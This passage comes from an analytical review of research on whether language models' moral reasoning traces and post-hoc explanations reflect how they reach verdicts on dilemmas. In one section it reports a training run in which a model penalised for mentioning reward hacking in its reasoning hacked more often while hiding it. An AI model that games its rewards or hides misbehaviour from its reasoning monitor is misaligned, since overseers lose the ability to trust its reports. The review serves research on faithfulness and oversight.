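Huang and colleagues favor the view that models deliberate across theories, using each to bring out a different aspect of the case before combining them. One of Llama's traces fits this view well. Margo sees the neighbors' children riding bikes over her flower bed and can shout at them or call their parents. Llama considers respect for property, the children's probable ignorance of the damage, and how the children and parents would each feel. It then recommends calling the parents, which protects the flowers without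 frightening children who meant no harm. The judge recorded a change of theory at every transition, but the considerations jointly support the recommendation. Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models matched the benchmark labels less often when told to use a single theory.

Models may also assemble suitable-sounding moral remarks without connecting them. Another of Llama's traces fits this description better. Someone asks for a ride to school, and the other person's excuse is that the car was towed yesterday. The trace covers responsibility and honesty, then the requester's genuine need for transportation, then empathy, and ends with the conclusion that a temporary need for assistance is justifiable. It leaves out the fact that a person without a car can't give anyone a ride. The verdict still counted as correct because the excuse was reasonable.

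*MoReBench* offers some broader evidence of weak connections. Its experts wrote separate criteria for identifying the relevant considerations and for explaining how to trade them off, and traces from 14 models met 52.7% of the first kind and 47.9% of the second. Claude Opus 4.1's trace for one scenario contained the phrase "balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks" but proposed no concrete solution. The gap of about five points between the two kinds of criteria is small, however, and models that traded considerations off poorly usually also missed many of them.

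Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue more directly that models' moral language can fail to reflect their moral reasoning. They had judge models sort more than 600 responses from 13 models by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults, and the average stage hardly varied across six dilemmas. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally lies behind such language.

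Their results support the loose-assembly view only indirectly. They acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the language that developers reward in training, so high scores are unsurprising whether or not a model reasons well. Kohlberg also graded people's reasons, not their decisions. Someone at any stage could say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so it is doubtful that a choice alone can be assigned a stage. For most of the models, reasons and choices were broadly aligned.

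*Incoherent by Design?* found that even when models were told to keep to one theory, they were inconsistent across closely related cases in up to 78% of comparisons in the most extreme settings. This suggests that a model can use a theory's vocabulary without applying the theory consistently. But the study used few scenarios, and because it compared answers to separate prompts, it doesn't show how consistent the steps within one trace are.

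Researchers can't use the switch rate to decide between the two views, because Margo's trace and the trace about the towed car both score 1. The traces differ in whether the last step uses the earlier ones. Researchers could test this by rewriting step 3 so that the consequences favor the other option, then letting the model continue. Step 4 should at least reflect the change if the model was combining its considerations, but the model might finish as before if it was only assembling remarks.

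## Reasoning before the verdict and explanations after it

The reasons a model writes after its verdict can't have helped produce that verdict, but they could match the reasons it would have written beforehand. To test whether they do, Samway and colleagues ran their self-driving car dilemmas in two orders. Models reasoned step by step before answering "A" or "B" in one order, and answered before giving their reasoning in the other.

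### The order experiment

The table gives the averages across all models, with the consequentialist-deontological gap on the left and the larger-group rate on the right.

| Difference between the groups | Gap, reasoning first | Gap, verdict first | Larger-group rate, reasoning first | Larger-group rate, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.364 | +0.576 | 0.783 | 0.610 |
| Fitness | +0.028 | +0.243 | 0.795 | 0.648 |
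| Social status | −0.042 | +0.103 | 0.769 | 0.632 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| **Overall** | **+0.052** | **+0.230** | **0.792** | **0.641** |

Explanations were more consequentialist than reasoning traces in all four kinds of dilemma. Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the weighted considerations in traces and 62% in explanations, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −8.746, p < 0.001). Models also saved the larger group less often when they had to answer first.

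The average of +0.052 doesn't support the claim in Samway and colleagues' abstract that traces favor deontology. The table shows only that traces are less consequentialist than explanations. Leaving out the age dilemmas would make the average for traces slightly negative but would barely change the shift between the two orders, which is at least 0.14 in every row.

An earlier study also found that models' explanations tend to appeal to outcomes. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide on classic dilemmas and then explain their decisions. In one, a lifeboat is too small for all nine people on a sinking ship. All six models explained their choices with utilitarian calculations about the group's survival, but they disagreed about whom to save. Their choices ranged from an elderly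 grandmother to an able-bodied sailor. The models may have made different predictions about who would help the group survive, or they may have found a utilitarian argument for whomever they had already picked.

That study had no reasoning-first condition, so it can't show whether the explanations differed from what the models would have written before giving a verdict. It also groups fairness with consequentialism when discussing the models' moral priorities, but Samway and colleagues classify egalitarian reasons as deontological. Some reasons that Neuman and colleagues regard as consequentialist would therefore lower the gap in the order experiment.

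### Justifying a choice already made

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to answer immediately relies on patterns it learned in training, such as associations with people's demographic characteristics, and then writes a consequentialist justification. For example, it might pick a doctor over a homeless man because it learned favorable associations with doctors, and then write that the doctor will save future patients. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

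People's justifications, too, can differ from what guides their judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked people to judge pairs of dilemmas and justify their judgments. They examined three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. People generally appealed to the principles about action and contact, but not to the one about means, even though it guided their judgments. Many philosophers use that principle to distinguish the footbridge from the switch. Language models seem to have no trouble stating it. Claude and GPT-5.5 both did so when they refused to push the stranger off the footbridge in Madur's study. But a model might state a principle without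 following it.

### More talk of outcomes, fewer lives saved

The two halves of the table seem to conflict. Models that answered first wrote more about outcomes, but they less often chose the option that let more people survive, which is the most obvious good outcome.

This is possible partly because consequentialist considerations include much more than the number of lives. Suppose a model saves one doctor over five criminals and explains that the doctor will contribute more to society. That explanation has a gap of +1, the highest possible, but the choice adds nothing to the larger-group rate. Samway and colleagues use the same dilemma to illustrate how reasoning before choosing can help, since it makes models more likely to save the five criminals.

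The larger-group rate also uses only dilemmas with unequal groups, while the gap includes equal ones. When one man and one woman are at risk, a model that reasons first can write that it has no basis for preferring either and must choose at random, which counts as deontological. A model that has already answered "A" may be less likely to write that it chose at random. It might instead cite a difference between the two people, and many of the available differences, such as a longer life or a better chance of survival, count as consequentialist.

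A third possibility is that models sometimes choose a letter out of habit. A model that always answered "A" would have a larger-group rate of 0.5. If half of the verdict-first answers came from such a habit, and the other half saved the larger group as often as the reasoning-first answers did, the overall rate would be:

(0.5 + 0.792) / 2 = 0.646

This is almost exactly the observed 0.641. The match shows that the drop could occur without any demographic associations, though not that habit is the cause. Samway and colleagues found that models whose answers changed when the options were swapped also had lower larger-group rates, although they report this only for the reasoning-first order. Comparing answers across both orders of the options would help to separate the explanations, because a model that favors doctors will save the doctor in either position, while one that favors "A" will save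 him only when he is listed first.

It is also unclear whether reasoning first helps because models weigh moral reasons or because they go over the facts again. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models had up to 512 tokens before acting either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Moral reasoning moved the choices of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 further toward their own moral judgments than restatement did. Adding a restatement condition to the car dilemmas would show how much of the rise from 0.641 to 0.792 comes from restating facts such as the number of people on each side.

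### Different verdicts and a different heading

The order experiment compares separate runs, so an explanation and a trace for the same dilemma may defend opposite choices. This alone could make the gap differ between the two orders. Suppose a model always justifies saving a boy by his longer remaining life (+1) and saving an elderly man by his vulnerability (−1). If it saves the boy 70% of the time when it reasons first and 80% of the time when it answers first, its average gap will be +0.4 in the first case and +0.6 in the second. These invented averages are close to the real ones for age, +0.364 and +0.576, even though the model explains each choice the same way in both orders.

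Samway and colleagues could reduce this problem without collecting new data. They took five samples from most models for each dilemma in each order, so many traces and explanations from the same model will support the same choice and could be compared. If the gap still differed between the matched traces and explanations, different verdicts would be a much less likely cause.

The heading above the reasoning also differed between the two orders. In the reasoning-first order, it was "Scratchpad". When Samway and colleagues moved that heading below the decision, most responses still began with the scratchpad. They suspected that the word itself triggers step-by-step thinking, so they replaced it with "Reasoning" in the verdict-first order. If the heading can affect the order of a response, it might also affect which reasons a model writes. Their discussion of limitations cites evidence that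 even replacing spaces with newlines can significantly alter models' responses.

Adding a condition with "Reasoning" placed before the decision would isolate the effect of the heading. If the gap stayed near +0.05, the heading would make little difference. If it rose to about +0.23, the heading could account for the whole shift, and the order of the two parts might not matter.

The rest of the instruction apparently stayed the same, so models that had already answered still had to give their "step-by-step thought process and consideration of relevant factors", which is an odd request after a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot "Why did you choose A?" wants a justification, and might get a different mix of reasons. So we may not learn much from the experiment about the explanations people usually receive.

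Discarded responses are another possible source of bias. When a model refused to answer or ignored the required format, Samway and colleagues retried, making up to ten attempts in total. A refusal on the grounds that the model can't rank human lives is deontological reasoning, and a retry removes it from the data. If one order led to more refusals than the other, that alone would make the remaining texts differ. The effect is probably small, since most models needed fewer than two attempts on average and most failures were formatting errors. But Samway and colleagues noticed that subtle prompt changes could have a fairly large effect on how often models gave a usable response.

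Errors by the judge model could also contribute to the shift, since the human raters never checked its labels on explanations.

### Comparisons within one response

A trace and an explanation from the same response concern the same verdict, which removes the biggest problem with comparing separate runs. No study has yet compared the two by ethical theory, but Madur comes close. The table expands the earlier comparison between the theory Madur's word-counting program assigned to each thinking-mode trace and the self-label that followed the verdict.

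| Model | Traces with at least one cue word | Agreement with self-label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 298 of 298 | 92% | 89–95% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 296 of 296 | 92% | 89–95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 264 of 265 | 90% | 87–94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 of 200 | 58% | 48–68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 286 | 24% | 8–40% |

The low figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 are weak evidence that these models mislabel their reasoning. Claude's 24% represents only six matches. In addition, Madur had the full reasoning of DeepSeek and Qwen, but only summaries from OpenAI and short, summary-like text from Anthropic. A mismatch could occur because the summary left out the vocabulary of the original trace.

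The high figures are more informative, but they don't rule out a shift toward consequentialism after the verdict. DeepSeek's trace and self-label disagreed in 8% of responses. If all of these responses had a deontological trace and a utilitarian label, the utilitarian share would be eight percentage points higher after the verdict than before it. That is nearly as large as the nine-point difference in the order experiment, although that experiment counted considerations rather than responses. If the disagreements were evenly split between the two directions, there would be no overall shift. Madur reports only the total, but has released the cue counts for every response, so anyone could check the direction.

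The trace and the label come from the same run, which matters because a model's self-label varied among its three answers in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, even within a single mode. Comparing a trace from one run with a label from another would therefore produce some disagreements even if every label matched its own trace.

A single self-label is also a poor substitute for an explanation. The sentences of reasoning that followed the label would serve better, but Madur did not classify them.

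*MoReBench* compares traces with final responses in a different way. It scored both against the experts' criteria and then correlated the scores across 14 models. Because longer texts tend to satisfy more criteria, the main comparison adjusts each score for length:

adjusted score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

The correlation between the adjusted scores was moderate but not statistically significant (r = 0.472, p = 0.08). Without the adjustment, it was 0.209 (p = 0.47).

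Even the moderate correlation depends on two models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote final responses of a little over 2,000 characters, compared with 4,000 to 6,400 for the other models, so the adjustment gave their responses by far the highest scores. Their traces were also fairly short and scored well after adjustment. Without these two models, the correlation in the published scores drops to about 0.09. The original correlation may therefore reflect Claude's brevity more than any tendency for good traces to lead to good responses.

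*MoReBench* concludes from the moderate correlation that traces are "moderately faithful" in moral evaluation. That is too strong, because the scores measure the quality of the trace and the response, not whether they agree. A model could write an excellent trace about duties and an excellent response about outcomes, and both would score well. The correlation is also across models, so it can't show whether a particular response follows from its trace.

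The scores show that final responses often contain considerations missing from the traces. DeepSeek-V3.1's traces satisfied 48.9% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, while its final responses satisfied 71.2%. DeepSeek's traces are available in full, so missing text can't explain the difference. Its responses were about three times as long as the traces, which gave it room to add points. If the added considerations tended to be about outcomes, the responses would look more consequentialist than the traces even if the model kept all its original reasons.

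*MoReBench* comes closest to comparing theories in the tests that assign the model one. Final responses scored higher on average than reasoning traces, by 11.5 points for Kantian deontology and 11.2 points for Benthamite utilitarianism, so utilitarian reasoning did not improve more than Kantian reasoning. But because the models were told which theory to use, these results provide little evidence about which reasons they would add on their own.

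*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines both reasoning traces and explanations, but doesn't sort either by ethical theory. It counts confident and uncertain words in the explanations, and checks whether three models reconsider or verify their conclusions in the traces. The study could help show whether models sound surer after a verdict than before it, but only if someone applied the same measure to both texts.

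### Traces as a baseline

A model's reasoning trace, like the explanation it gives after the verdict, may misrepresent its real reasoning, because training can change what a model writes in its trace without making a similar change in what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During a small training run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, even though solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had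 no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The same thing could happen to moral language, although the example doesn't involve moral dilemmas. If training rewarded models for writing about dignity and equal worth, their traces could become more deontological while their choices stayed the same. The risk is greater for the ordinary models in the order experiment than for models that reason separately before they reply. An ordinary model's step-by-step reasoning is part of its reply, so when developers train it on people's preferences between replies, they train the reasoning too. Kasat and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who make the related argument that reasoning traces are better understood as a learned style than as a faithful record of deliberation.

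Asking a model for its reasoning can also influence the trace. Huang and colleagues avoided asking models to "verbalize" their thoughts because they worried that the request would impose a structure on the reasoning. The car-crash prompt includes such a request, for a thought process and relevant factors.

Different kinds of trace can also give different results. In the six pairs of ordinary and reasoning-trained models described earlier, the average gap was −0.08 in the ordinary models' traces and +0.09 in the reasoning-trained models' traces. That difference is nearly as large as the one between traces and explanations in the order experiment, so explanations might look much more consequentialist than one kind of trace and about the same as the other.

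In these pairs, the reasoning-trained models saved the larger group more often than the ordinary models did, at average rates of 0.95 and 0.82. This is also evidence against the idea that reasoning before a verdict generally makes models more deontological. Talk of outcomes and the number of lives saved rose together here, but moved in opposite directions in the order experiment.

### A blind comparison of both texts

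A better experiment would compare a trace and an explanation from the same response. Researchers could give a dilemma to an open-weight reasoning model, save its full trace and verdict, and then ask why it chose that option. A judge would classify the trace and the explanation without knowing which was which, and the researchers would subtract the trace's gap from the explanation's gap for each response. If models justify their choices by outcomes more than they reason about outcomes beforehand, the average difference should be above zero. If the order experiment's result came only from different verdicts, the average should be close to zero.

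To keep the judge from knowing whether a text is a trace or an explanation, one model could rewrite each text as a plain list of considerations, leaving out the final choice, and a second model could classify the list. Hiding the headings wouldn't be enough, because traces often contain false starts and second thoughts that a polished explanation leaves out. Human raters would need to check both the rewriting and the classification on a sample of traces and explanations.

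The researchers should also record which considerations the explanation drops and which it adds. Suppose a trace mentions that a boy has more years to live and that all lives have equal worth, but the explanation mentions only the years. The gap rises because the explanation omits the reason that didn't support the model's choice, not because it adds a new one. Adding that the boy might become a doctor would be better evidence of after-the-fact justification.

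A model that can still read its trace may simply summarize it, so its explanation could match the trace more closely than a true post-hoc explanation would. The researchers should collect a second explanation after deleting the trace, when the model sees only the dilemma and its verdict. If this second explanation were more consequentialist than the first, it would support the hypothesis that models appeal to outcomes when they have to justify a choice without earlier reasoning to draw on.

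Researchers could also tell the model that it had chosen the option it rejected, and ask it to explain that choice. If it defended both options with equally confident predictions about outcomes, we would have little reason to trust its explanations as accounts of how it decided.

Madur's released data would allow a first comparison of reasoning and explanations with little effort. It includes 594 full traces from DeepSeek and Qwen, nearly all followed by a verdict and a short explanation that nobody has yet classified. The main drawback is that the models had to name an ethical theory just before writing the explanation, which may have led them to give reasons that fit the theory they named.

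## Whether the invoked theory predicts the verdict

Someone who knows which ethical theory a model invoked might expect to be able to guess its verdict. That expectation combines three claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Models that invoke a theory more often make different choices from models that invoke it less often.
2. When responses to the same dilemma invoke different theories, they tend to reach different verdicts.
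3. The theory improves on the guess that someone could make from the dilemma alone.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first claim, because researchers have mainly compared averages for whole models.

### Theories and choices across models

Samway and colleagues plotted how much more consequentialist than deontological each model's reasoning was overall against how often the model saved the larger group. They found no strong correlation.

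The connection is also loose in other parts of their data. The gap before the verdict varied widely between the four kinds of dilemma, but the larger-group rate did not differ significantly and was highest for gender, where the reasoning was most deontological. Across the six pairs for reasoning training and the four for preference tuning, the larger-group rate rose every time, while the gap rose in six of the ten pairs and fell in the other four.

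Individual considerations were more informative than the gap. For each of the 16 considerations on their list, Samway and colleagues correlated its share of a model's reasoning with how often the model saved the larger group, and some of the correlations were strong. Models that gave a larger share of their reasoning to Max Number of Lives saved the larger group more often, as expected. The same was true of Egalitarianism, which Samway and colleagues classify under the opposite theory.

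This helps to explain why the gap predicts so little. Two invented models show how the considerations can cancel out:

| Share of considerations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Max Number of Lives (consequentialist) | 20% | 40% |
| Max Future Contribution (consequentialist) | 30% | 10% |
| Egalitarianism (deontological) | 20% | 40% |
| Save the Underprivileged (deontological) | 30% | 10% |
| **Gap** | **0** | **0** |

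Model B rarely ranks people by status or usefulness, so it would probably save the larger group much more often than Model A. The gap is 0 for both.

Samway and colleagues conclude that models which save larger groups reason about the equal value of all lives as well as the number of lives. This is plausible, since five lives outweigh one if every life counts the same. But the correlation could also arise because the two measures cover different sets of dilemmas. The shares of considerations appear to include dilemmas with equal groups, while the larger-group rate excludes them. A model that consistently counted lives would then give egalitarian reasons mostly in dilemmas with no larger group to save. Recalculating the shares using only dilemmas with unequal groups would show whether the correlation remains.

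Some of the negative correlations may arise partly because the shares add up to 100%. If the models that more often save the larger group also cite Max Number of Lives more, they must cite something else less. That other consideration could correlate negatively with the larger-group rate even if it had no influence on any choice.

The correlations were generally much stronger for reasoning written before the verdict than for explanations written after it. Samway and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning therefore gives a more faithful picture of how models decide, although they note that they can't establish causality. But explanations made up to justify a verdict should fit it very well. A model that has just chosen to save five people over one has an obvious justification, and if it always used that justification, the correlation would be strong. Weak correlations are therefore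 not clear evidence of rationalization. They might instead reflect noisier choices, such as answering "A" regardless of the question, which would weaken the correlation with every consideration.

### From models to single responses

Each data point in these correlations is one model's average over many responses. These averages can correlate perfectly even if the invoked theory and the verdict are unrelated across the responses of each model. The table illustrates this with 100 invented responses from each of three models.

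| Model | Responses that cite the number of lives | Of these, how many save the larger group | Of the rest, how many save the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 18 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Medium | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Large | 70 | 56 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Across the three models, how often a model cites the number of lives correlates perfectly with how often it saves the larger group. But the medium model saves the larger group 70% of the time whether or not it cites the number of lives, so the citation doesn't help a reader predict the verdict in a single response from that model.

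Differences in capability could produce this pattern, since more capable models save the larger group more often and may also be more likely to mention numbers. Similar training could also contribute. The study's list of models includes 20 entries from Alibaba's Qwen family, and related models may write and choose in similar ways without either causing the other.

### The dilemma behind both

Pooling responses from different dilemmas can create the same illusion. For example, a study might collect 100 responses to the switch case and 100 to the footbridge case, each citing either outcomes or duty.

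| | Responses that cite outcomes | Responses that cite duty |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81 of 90 permit the act (90%) | 9 of 10 permit it (90%) |
| Footbridge | 1 of 10 permits it (10%) | 9 of 90 permit it (10%) |
| **Both cases together** | **82 of 100 permit it (82%)** | **18 of 100 permit it (18%)** |

Within each case, the invoked theory does not predict the verdict. It appears to be a strong predictor in the pooled data (bottom row) because the dilemma influences both the theory invoked and the verdict.

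Someone who knows only which theory a model invoked can guess "permitted" for outcomes and "forbidden" for duty, and will be right 82% of the time. Someone who knows only the dilemma will be right 90% of the time, and knowing the theory as well does not improve that accuracy.

A dilemma could affect the verdict through the reasons. The footbridge case might lead a model to cite the principle that people are not mere tools, and therefore to refuse. In the invented data, that explanation looks doubtful because refusals are just as common among the ten footbridge responses that cite outcomes as among the others. Real data may not allow this comparison, since every response to a dilemma might invoke the same theory.

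The label matches the verdict in all ten answers that Madur prints for the switch and footbridge cases, but this is weak evidence that the label predicts the verdict. In the switch case, all five models gave the same label and the same verdict, so there is no variation to explain. In the footbridge case, Gemini was the only model to approve of pushing and the only one to use the utilitarian label. Assigning that label to one of the five models at random would produce the same match 20% of the time.

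### Kohlberg's stages and models' actions

Kasat and colleagues compared reasons with actions in individual responses but classified the reasons by Kohlberg's stages of moral development rather than by ethical theory. The six dilemmas were Heinz and the drug, a trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered under three kinds of prompt, including one that asked it to respond as a moral philosopher.

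The association between stage and action was strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (p < 0.001) on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. However, the pooled trolley data in the previous table have a V of 0.64, even though the invoked theory doesn't predict the verdict within either case. A high V for pooled dilemmas therefore doesn't show that reasons predict actions within any of them, and Kasat and colleagues do not report a V that controls for the dilemma.

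Kasat and colleagues also found that nearly all responses broke a rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed the rule in the doctor dilemma. Responses were divided only in the lifeboat and Heinz dilemmas. The researchers conclude that the action depends on the nature of the dilemma, not on the model.

The average stage, by contrast, ranged only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. If the stage barely changes between dilemmas and the action changes mostly between dilemmas, stage and action should be only weakly associated. A rough calculation from the published averages, treating every response as Stage 5 or 6, gives a maximum V of about 0.4, even if stage and action matched perfectly in the two dilemmas where responses were divided. The reported 0.61 may therefore be based on a different classification of actions from "rule-breaking"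 and "rule-following".

It is also unclear how much the stages varied. In one of the paper's tables, 14% of responses are below Stage 5, but a breakdown by model shows such responses only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. They make up about 11% of each of those two models' responses, which would be less than 2% of the total.

The association varied across models. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches between the stage of their reasons and their actions, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode had the smallest. Kasat and colleagues call these mismatches a failure of logical coherence.

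That charge requires a way to tell which action fits which stage, but Kohlberg's stages classify only reasons. When Kasat and colleagues plot actions against stages, they expect the highest stages to go with principled rule-breaking. But a doctor who tells a patient a painful truth because everyone has a right to know about their own life is following a rule because of a universal principle. Another doctor might withhold the truth because of an equally universal duty to prevent suffering. Both could be reasoning at Stage 6. A model that gives a high-stage reason for a conventional act may therefore be coherent.

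The example also shows why the study can't establish whether ethical theories predict verdicts. The first doctor gives a deontological reason and the second gives one that is at least partly about outcomes, but a classifier could put both in the same stage. Even a perfect association between stage and action wouldn't show whether consequentialist and deontological reasons lead to different choices.

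### Changed labels and unchanged verdicts

Another test for a connection is whether a model's verdict changes when its theory does. Madur compared the same models in instant and thinking modes, using the majority of three answers in each mode. The table shows how often the majority verdict and the majority self-label changed between modes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Verdict changed | Self-label changed |
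|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% (0–3%) | 9% (4–15%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% (0–3%) | 10% (4–16%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% (2–11%) | 11% (5–18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% (3–14%) | 19% (12–27%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% (4–15%) | 15% (8–22%) |

With about 100 scenarios per model, this amounts to 64 changed labels and 25 changed verdicts. Even if every changed verdict came with a changed label, the other 39 label changes did not change the verdict.

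This doesn't show that the theory is irrelevant to the verdict, because different theories often support the same verdict. A model could excuse a hungry parent's theft on grounds of care in one mode and welfare in the other. The label can also change more easily than the verdict, since the model chooses from six labels but only two verdicts, yes or no. And some answers contain reasons from two theories, so a model might change the label while giving much the same reasons.

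If the invoked theory predicts the verdict, verdicts should change more often in the scenarios where labels change. DeepSeek's label changed in 19 scenarios and its verdict in eight. If all eight were among the 19, its verdict changed in 42% of the scenarios where its label did and in none of the others, which would be a strong connection. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, both would occur in only one or two scenarios on average. The published totals fit either possibility, but anyone could count the overlap in Madur's released answers.

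Some of the changes would have happened without a change of mode. When Madur asked the same model the same question three times in one mode, the verdicts were not all the same in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the labels in 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. These ranges look similar to the changes in the table, but they count any disagreement among three answers, while the table compares majorities, which a single odd answer does not change.

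If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three attempts will disagree 75% of the time, and the majority answers from two separate sets of three will differ 50% of the time. The second figure is two-thirds of the first, and the fraction is smaller when one answer is more likely than the other. So for a choice between two answers, chance alone should change the majority in at most two-thirds as many scenarios as show any disagreement. For the most variable models, that limit is about 15% of scenarios for labels and 5% for verdicts.

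Chance therefore probably doesn't explain all of the largest changes, 19% for labels and 9% for verdicts, but it could explain many of the smaller ones. Labels also vary more than verdicts between repeated runs, so the finding that labels change more often doesn't depend on thinking.

### Evidence from individual responses

None of these studies predicts individual verdicts from the ethical theories a model invokes, and a search found no other study that does. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* comes close by comparing the moral content of models' reasons for and against reporting someone, but it classifies that content by psychological moral foundations rather than ethical theories. Huang and colleagues classify reasoning by theory, but they relate changes of theory to agreement with benchmark labels, not to which verdict the model reached.

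Some evidence suggests that the same theory can accompany different answers. *Incoherent by Design?* reports contradictions between a model's answers to three versions of a scenario under one assigned theory. The researchers found them by translating the answers into statements of formal logic about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. But the models tested, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, are small, and differences in wording between the versions may have justified some of the differences in their answers.

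The closest evidence about individual responses comes from the triage experiment in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. Models chose which of two groups to save, such as five rich people or four poor people. The researchers examined traces in which a model chose a group with at least two fewer people than the other. When the prompt contained no cue favoring either group, the most common main reason was the number of years people had left to live (28.0%). Helping disadvantaged people was the main reason in 11.4%.

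Another 11.4% gave saving more lives as the main reason, although the model had just chosen the option that saved fewer, so someone who read only the reason would have guessed the wrong verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 36 of these 38 traces. The researchers think it confused the two options, reasoning in favor of one and then naming the other.

The traces about remaining years show a different limit on prediction. If a model has to choose between saving five young people and seven old people, counting years may favor the young, while counting lives favors the old. Both reasons are consequentialist, so predicting the verdict requires knowing which one the model invoked. This fits the finding by Samway and colleagues that single considerations correlate with choices better than the overall gap does.

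The 11.4% covers only traces selected for their outcome, so it doesn't measure how often the stated reason would mispredict the choice. In this experiment, models with reasoning saved the larger group about 97% of the time. In 1,000 such choices, 30 would favor the smaller group, and about three of those traces would cite saving more lives. If 90% of the other 970 traces also cited saving more lives, a figure invented for illustration, then 873 of the 876 traces citing it would end in saving the larger group, or 99.7%. Among the remaining 124 traces, 97 would, or 78%. The reason would then be a useful predictor despite DeepSeek's mistakes. Testing the 90% assumption would require classifying traces that ended in saving the larger group as well.

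The same study compared how traces treated a cue in the prompt, such as a user's stated preference, with how far the choices shifted. The shift toward the cue was comparatively large when the traces mostly accepted it, and the median shift was zero when they mostly rejected it. But some choices shifted strongly when the traces didn't mention the cue, so the written reasoning was informative on average but unreliable in individual cases.

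### A test within each dilemma

Samway and colleagues already have the data for a direct test, because they recorded the considerations and the verdict for every response and sampled most models five times per dilemma. The test would compare only responses from the same model to the same dilemma. For dilemmas with unequal groups, a suitable equation is:

log-odds of saving the larger group = baseline for this model and dilemma + b × gap of this response

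The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of saving the larger group to the chance of saving the smaller one. The baseline accounts for everything that stays the same across the five samples, including the model's capability and the people at risk. If b is zero, the balance of theories doesn't help predict the verdict once the model and dilemma are known. If b is positive, the more consequentialist responses save the larger group more often. Replacing the gap with the 16 separate considerations would show whether they predict the verdict better than the theories do.

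A set of five responses can't help to estimate b if all five give the same verdict, and many models would produce few sets with differing verdicts. Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode, for example, had a larger-group rate of 1.00. Madur's scenarios have a similar limitation, since all five models gave the same instant-mode verdict in 79 of the 100, and individual models seldom changed their verdict between runs. In such cases, knowing the theory can hardly improve a prediction based on the dilemma alone, no matter how closely the model follows its reasons.

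Verdicts vary more on contested dilemmas, so the invoked theory could explain more there. In Madur's version of Loop, where the trolley stops only if it hits the one worker, Claude and GPT-5.5 forbade turning it, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen permitted it. In the triage experiment, GPT-5.2 with reasoning saved the larger group in about 80% of choices between rich and poor people, compared with more than 98% when the groups differed in other ways. Verdicts on everyday conflicts also vary somewhat. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models contradicted their own earlier verdicts on 4–13% of dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

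Here too, the judge model should receive only text that doesn't reveal the choice. Even then, b would be positive if a model reached its verdict early and then wrote a trace to support it, so only an experiment that changes the reasons can show whether the verdict depends on them.

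## Changing the theory to see whether the verdict follows

Researchers can test whether a theory affects the verdict by choosing the theory themselves. If a model answers the doctor's dilemma once as a Kantian and once as a utilitarian, the dilemma can't explain a difference between the verdicts, because it is the same both times. Researchers have intervened in the instructions a model reads, in its internal activity while it writes, and in its training. In each case, the intervention could change the verdict without acting through the written reasons.

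### Accuracy under an assigned theory

Huang and colleagues gave 100 scenarios to six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The prompt either required structured steps or allowed a free-form reply, and it either assigned a theory or let the model choose which theories to use. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the benchmark labels.

| | Model chooses its theories | Prompt assigns one theory |
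|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form reply | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Structure raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points when models could mix theories, but not when they had to keep to one. Five of the six models showed this pattern.

These accuracy figures don't measure how many verdicts changed. With structured steps, assigning a theory lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, so at least 7.4% of verdicts changed. Many more could have changed, since changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong. On yes-or-no questions, up to 86% of verdicts could have changed and still produced the same two accuracy figures. For free-form replies, accuracy was nearly equal, which could happen whether almost no verdicts changed or most did.

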